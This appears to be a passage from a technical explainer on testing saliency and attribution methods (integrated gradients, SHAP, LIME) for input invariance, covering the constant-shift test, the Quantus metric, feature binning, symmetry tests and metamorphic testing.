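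For tabular data, LIME draws altered rows using statistics from the training set. Patel notes that, by default, the LIME library also divides each continuous feature into quartiles and fits the linear model to indicators of which quartile a value falls in. If the user recalculates the statistics after a constant shift and reuses the same random draws, the altered rows and quartile boundaries all move by m. Every value stays in its quartile, so LIME passes. For the main experiment, Patel switched the quartiles off, so LIME fitted the linear model to the feature values themselves. LIME still passes, because the intercept absorbs the shift and the slopes stay the same. Patel's equation for KernelSHAP fails for LIME when q groups ages into bins, because a line fitted to exact ages differs from one fitted to binned ages. In Patel's check, the coefficients differed by up to 0.016.

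### Binning age and merging races

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied changes that data engineers make more often than adding a constant. They used two sets of 2018 census survey records from Virginia, one of 46,144 people to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and one of 25,524 people to predict public health insurance coverage. Their models were XGBoost classifiers, which combine many decision trees.

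In the first set of experiments, they grouped ages into bins or merged racial categories, and trained a new model each time. On the income data, age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. The income data have only eight features, so a move of 20 places is possible only if the ranking lists each category of a feature such as occupation separately.

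The second set of experiments kept a model trained on the original data and changed only the data given to the explainer. For one person, replacing exact age with the median of one of 12 equally wide bins reduced age's score from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank from first to fifth. Hwang and colleagues then imagined a company that wants to hide its use of age from an auditor. A search program tried 300 sets of bin boundaries to lower age's rank, and usually lowered it more than equally wide bins did. The formal description of this attack contradicts the experimental set-up, because it has the model trained on the binned data. On the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

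These results do not show that SHAP fails the shift test, because binning makes some different inputs identical, which a constant shift never does. Suppose we replace the first feature of the two-feature network with 0.5 whenever it lies between 0 and 1. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) both become (0.5, 0), but f1 gives them different outputs, 1 and 3. No change of bias can make a network return both values for the same input.

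The model's decisions can therefore change too. Hwang and colleagues found that, on the income data, the scores still added up to the original decision in 88.6% of cases with two age bins and 94.6% with seven. SHAP scores account for the output at the binned input, so much of the shortfall probably comes from people for whom the fixed model made a different decision after binning. The retraining experiments changed the model itself, so a different explanation may be correct.

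Re-encoding can also change the set of features without losing information. One-hot encoding replaces a category with one yes-or-no column per value. A smoker column becomes "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no", and an explanation can split the credit for smoking status between them. Hwang and colleagues therefore add up the scores of all the race columns, but adding scores cannot restore the distinction lost when two races are merged.

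Suppose an engineer applies a shift test to a decision tree by recording age as years above 17. The tree has no first-layer bias to adjust, but lowering every age threshold by 17 also compensates for the shift. A split at 40 becomes a split at 23, and every person follows the same branches as before. SHAP then gives the same scores if the background ages are also reduced by 17.

Patel measured how much binning can change explanations while most decisions stay the same. He trained a random forest on 1994 US census data and left it unchanged while replacing the ages of 120 people with the midpoints of three, five or ten bins, with the bins chosen in two ways. Depending on the binning, the predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94%, the predicted class stayed the same but KernelSHAP's age score changed by more than repeated runs would normally produce. The feature ranking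 hardly changed, and the top three features typically stayed the same.

An unchanged predicted class is weaker evidence than the shift test provides, because the predicted probability can still change. Patel concedes that the experiment cannot separate the explainer's response to the new representation from the model's response to a different input. Separating them would require a change that preserves the model's output for every altered input the explainer tries. An exactly compensated shift does this if the background or other replacement values shift with the data.

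## Running the test and reading its result

Anyone with a trained network, some data and a saliency method can run the shift test in five steps:

1. Choose a constant shift m.
2. Build the compensated network f2.
3. Check that f2 at x + m gives the same class scores as f1 at x.
4. Compute both attribution maps and record every setting.
5. Compare the maps, using a tolerance set in advance.

The test works best with at least two shifts, one uniform and one non-uniform. Integrated gradients with a black baseline passes under a uniform shift but fails under a checkerboard, so a uniform shift alone would miss the failure. For pixels coded from 0 to 1, a sensible uniform shift is −1, as in the original experiment. A checkerboard works well as the non-uniform shift because its squares are easy to spot in a heatmap. For a table of measurements, subtracting each column's average gives a realistic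 non-uniform shift.

The shift should be about as large as the spread of the data. If pixels run from 0 to 255 and the shift is −1, a white pixel's gradient-times-input score changes by only about 0.4%, so the method could pass a test with a 1% tolerance.

### Checking the networks and setting a tolerance

Step 3 requires comparing the two networks' class scores, because padded convolutions can cause small errors that leave accuracy unchanged. The networks should also agree on the artificial inputs that the saliency method creates. For integrated gradients, f2 at b + m should match f1 at b, where b is the baseline, and the same should hold for a few blends of the baseline and the picture.

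The tester should record each method's settings, such as the baseline and number of steps for integrated gradients, the noise images for SmoothGrad, the first-layer rule and its bounds for LRP, and the background data for SHAP. For PatternAttribution, the tester should also record whether f2 reused the patterns of f1.

Another setting is whether the method explains the class score or the probability that the network calculates from it. When a probability is very close to 1, its gradient is close to 0, and a gradient-based map contains only tiny numbers. A program that ignores differences below some fixed size could then report a match between two quite different maps. Measuring the difference relative to the map avoids this:

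D = maxᵢ |A(f1, x)ᵢ − A(f2, x + m)ᵢ| / maxᵢ |A(f1, x)ᵢ|.

For gradient times input in the two-feature example, the maps are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The largest difference is 2 and the largest score in the first map is 2, so D is 1, or 100%.

D will rarely be exactly zero, even for a method that passes, because adding m to the input changes how the computer rounds numbers. Two methods with known results can help set the tolerance. Raw gradients should give a D close to zero, and gradient times input should usually give a much larger one. If raw gradients differ noticeably, the compensation is probably wrong. Occasionally the cause is a ReLU whose pre-activation is so close to zero that rounding switches it on or off. Higher numerical precision makes this less likely.

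The comparison should cover many pictures, because a method that fails the test can still give matching results on some of them, as gradient times input does at (0, 2).

### The metric in Quantus

Quantus includes the test as a metric called InputInvariance. Version 0.3.3 added the metric, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, a copy of the library's release notes. It works with PyTorch and TensorFlow models on images, tables and time series. The user supplies a model, inputs and a function that computes attributions. The metric shifts the inputs, changes the model's bias to compensate, and returns True if the attributions stay the same. The documentation mistakenly calls it a "Completeness test"; completeness is a different property.

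The metric accepts only a single constant shift, which is −1 by default. It therefore can't run the checkerboard test, and a result of True for integrated gradients with a black baseline applies only to uniform shifts. The default suits pixels coded from 0 to 1 but not most tabular data. Subtracting 1 from every column changes a yes-or-no column from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0, but lowers an income of $50,000 by only one dollar.

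The documentation for the step that builds f2 does not mention padding, and the step receives only the size of the shift and the shape of the input. Anyone who uses it on a network with a padded first layer should compare the two models' class scores before relying on the result. The documentation also gives no tolerance for comparing the maps, so it is safer to save both maps and calculate D as well.

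A fixed baseline in the user's attribution function will not shift with the data. So to test a black baseline, the function has to find the smallest pixel value in the images it receives.

### Absolute values and rescaling

Programs often take the absolute values of a map or rescale it before drawing it. Either step can hide a failure. At the input (0.5, 0.5), the two-feature network f1 outputs 1.5, and gradient times input gives (1, −0.5). Two uniform shifts change this map in different ways:

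| Shift | Map for f1 | Map for f2 | Processing | Both maps after processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−1, −1) | (1, −0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | Absolute values | (1, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (1, −0.5) | (3, −1.5) | Division by the largest score | (1, −0.5) |

The first shift reverses the sign of every score, so a feature that counted in favour of the output now counts against it. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so the maps match. The second shift triples every score, and dividing by the largest score removes that difference.

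These examples are extreme because both features have the same value. On a real image, the processing would normally hide only part of the difference, but that can be enough to bring the rest under the tolerance or make two heatmaps look alike.

The comparison should therefore use the raw, signed maps. Quantus leaves both kinds of processing off by default, but the example in its documentation turns absolute values on. Raw gradients pass the test either way, but the setting could mislead someone who copies the example to test another method.

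Rescaling positive and negative scores separately hides even more changes. It turns (1, −0.5) and (1, −1) into the same map, although the relative sizes of the two scores differ. According to Ecosyste.ms, Quantus replaced a default rescaling function in version 0.3.0 because the function treated positive and negative values differently.

### What a pass is worth

A method that scores every pixel 1 for every picture passes the shift test under any shift, but its map explains nothing because the method ignores both the network and the picture.

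An edge detector is a less obvious case. Suppose it scores each pixel in a row by subtracting the pixel to its left. For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the differences are 0, 1, 0 and −1. A shift of −1 changes the row to −1, −1, 0, 0, −1, but the differences stay the same. The same is true of any uniform shift, so the edge detector passes the test. On an MNIST digit, it would outline the strokes, and the result could easily be mistaken for an explanation, although the detector doesn't use the network. A checkerboard shift adds new edges and makes the detector fail, which is another reason to test a non-uniform shift.

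Input invariance is therefore at most a necessary property of a good explanation. The weight-randomisation test is also useful, because neither the constant map nor the edge detector changes when random weights replace the network's own. Quantus includes versions of that test too.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, met the same problem with a broader measure of stability, the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). It applies small changes, measures how far the explanation moves on average, and converts this drift, Δ, into a score:

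ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ).

An explanation that never changes scores 1 on the index. Different versions of the index use noise in the input, redundant features, successive versions of a model, changes in the data distribution, and neighbouring moments in a time series, but none uses the shift test. The closest example in the paper is a model that receives a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, where the credit given to one column should not reduce the credit given to the other. The shift test differs because it replaces one encoding with the other instead of supplying both.

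To show that stability alone isn't enough, Sengupta and colleagues compared the temporal version of the index with a measure of usefulness, the R² from predicting the target with the features an explainer ranks highest. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

| Explainer | Temporal reliability | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
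| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean attribution | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Label only | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The constant explainer is perfectly stable but useless. Sengupta and colleagues call such methods trivially invariant and reserve the term "non-trivial invariance" for explanations that still depend on the model and the input. They conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and suggest pairing the index with a separate requirement that the explanation be non-trivial or useful.

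Their R² is an imperfect measure of that requirement because it measures whether the chosen features predict the target, which they could do even if the network did not use them.

MCIR, their main example of non-trivial invariance, is also weak evidence. It has zero drift in every column of their results, but this is true by construction, according to a footnote. According to the same footnote, the entries for mutual information and HSIC, two statistical measures they class as trivially invariant, are dependence scores and not measured drifts. One drift for SHAP is negative, which the definition rules out.

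Their random baseline drifted less over time than integrated gradients, SHAP or DeepLIFT on all three datasets in the main comparison, so a tester who looked only at temporal reliability would have preferred it. On brain recordings, for example, its drift was 0.0042, compared with 0.0236 for integrated gradients.

### What a failure is worth

When the two maps differ, the next step is to repeat the test with the reference moved by m. The two results together help locate the cause:

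| Usual rule for the reference | Reference moved by m | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maps differ | Maps agree | The rule that chooses the reference |
| Maps differ | Maps differ | The method's formula, a setting that changed between runs, or an inexact f2 |

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline belongs in the first row, where the fairness objection applies. Gradient times input has no reference to adjust, so its failure comes from the formula.

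The reported result should name the method, the reference and the shift, as *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* does for integrated gradients and Deep Taylor Decomposition. For example, "integrated gradients with a zero baseline fails under a uniform shift of −1" is specific enough for someone else to check and use, whereas "integrated gradients fails" is too broad.

A failed test doesn't show which of the two maps is wrong. Possibly neither is, since each can be correct for its own baseline. The user still has to decide which baseline fits the question.

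### Symmetries of a single model

The shift test needs a second network because shifting the input would otherwise change the prediction. Some transformations leave a single network's output unchanged, and Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) built a test around these symmetries in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*.

One of their examples is a network that detects abnormal heartbeats in an electrocardiogram. Sliding the recording along in time, with the end wrapping round to the start, leaves the diagnosis the same. The right behaviour for the explanation depends on its type. A list of the most influential training examples should stay the same, which is explanation invariance. A saliency map should slide along with the heartbeat, which is explanation equivariance. If g is the transformation and f(gx) = f(x), a saliency method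 should satisfy

A(f, gx) = g A(f, x).

Crabbé and van der Schaar score a method by the average similarity between the two sides over all the transformations. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Some of their models have more than 10³² symmetries, so for those they average over a random sample.

For numerical maps they use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall scale. In the earlier example, it would give −1 for the map with reversed signs but a perfect 1 for the map with tripled scores, so it isn't enough on its own for a shift test.

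The experiments cover three types of explanation, five types of model, and four kinds of data and symmetry. In one case, a model gave a picture and its transformed version exactly the same probability of "t-shirt", but Gradient SHAP produced clearly different maps for the two. Averaging a method's explanations over the symmetries can improve its invariance.

A method can pass this test and fail the shift test. Take the earlier network

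f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1),

whose output stays the same when the two inputs swap places. Gradient times input gives (1, 0) at (1, 0) and (0, 1) at (0, 1), so the map swaps too, as it should. But under the shift of (−1, −1), the map changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1).

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline shows the same contrast. Crabbé and van der Schaar's guarantees for feature-importance methods hold only for certain baselines. When the transformation slides an image with wraparound, any baseline with the same value at every pixel is suitable, because sliding doesn't change it. A zero baseline therefore qualifies, but it still fails the constant-shift test if it stays at zero when the inputs are shifted.

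The shift test is not a special case of their framework, which covers finite groups of transformations that a matrix can perform, such as reordering pixels. Adding a constant m turns the all-zero input into m, which no matrix can do, and repeating the addition never returns the original input.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they can't say what the correct output of a program is. They change the input in a known way and check whether the outputs are related as they should be. The shift test has this form. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tests SHAP and LIME with five other relations.

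The researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices (8 features) and wine quality (11 features). They kept every model whose error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 models for house prices and 27 for wine. A group of almost equally accurate models like this is called a Rashomon set. They then added a fixed amount to one feature at a time, without adjusting the model, and compared the change in the prediction with the explanation.

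The table gives the share of cases that violated each relation. For low-scored features, it gives the share of those features that violated the relation.

| Expected relation | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The highest-scored feature moves the prediction more than the lowest-scored one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
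| Models with different top features are each more sensitive to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| Changing a low-scored feature has little effect on the prediction or explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Spieker and colleagues caution that a violation doesn't necessarily mean that the explainer failed. For example, in the two-feature network at (0.2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Baseline Shapley gives (0.4, −1), so the second feature's score is larger in magnitude. But adding 0.1 to the first feature changes the output by 0.2, while adding 0.1 to the second changes it by only −0.1. The scores correctly divide the change in output from the baseline, but they break the first and last relations because those relations measure sensitivity, as a gradient does.

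LIME's results for wine resemble a trivial pass. LIME named the same top feature for almost every model and wine, so there were too few disagreements to test the third relation, yet it got a perfect score on the version of the measure that includes all pairs of models. Spieker and colleagues don't settle whether one feature really dominates or LIME makes different models look alike.

None of the five relations compares two encodings of the same data. All the features were standardised before training, so the experiment could not show how either explainer would respond to a change of zero point.

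### Reporting the baseline and the encoding

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions. A study that follows it has to state five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of any altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores through a network. A baseline counts as a reference, so the study has to report it.

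A reference of "all zeros" is ambiguous without the input encoding, which is not one of these five choices. A study of MNIST could remove the ambiguity by stating, "Pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the baseline is black." If the study also reports a shift test, it should give the shift, how f2 compensates for it, whether the reference moved, and the tolerance.
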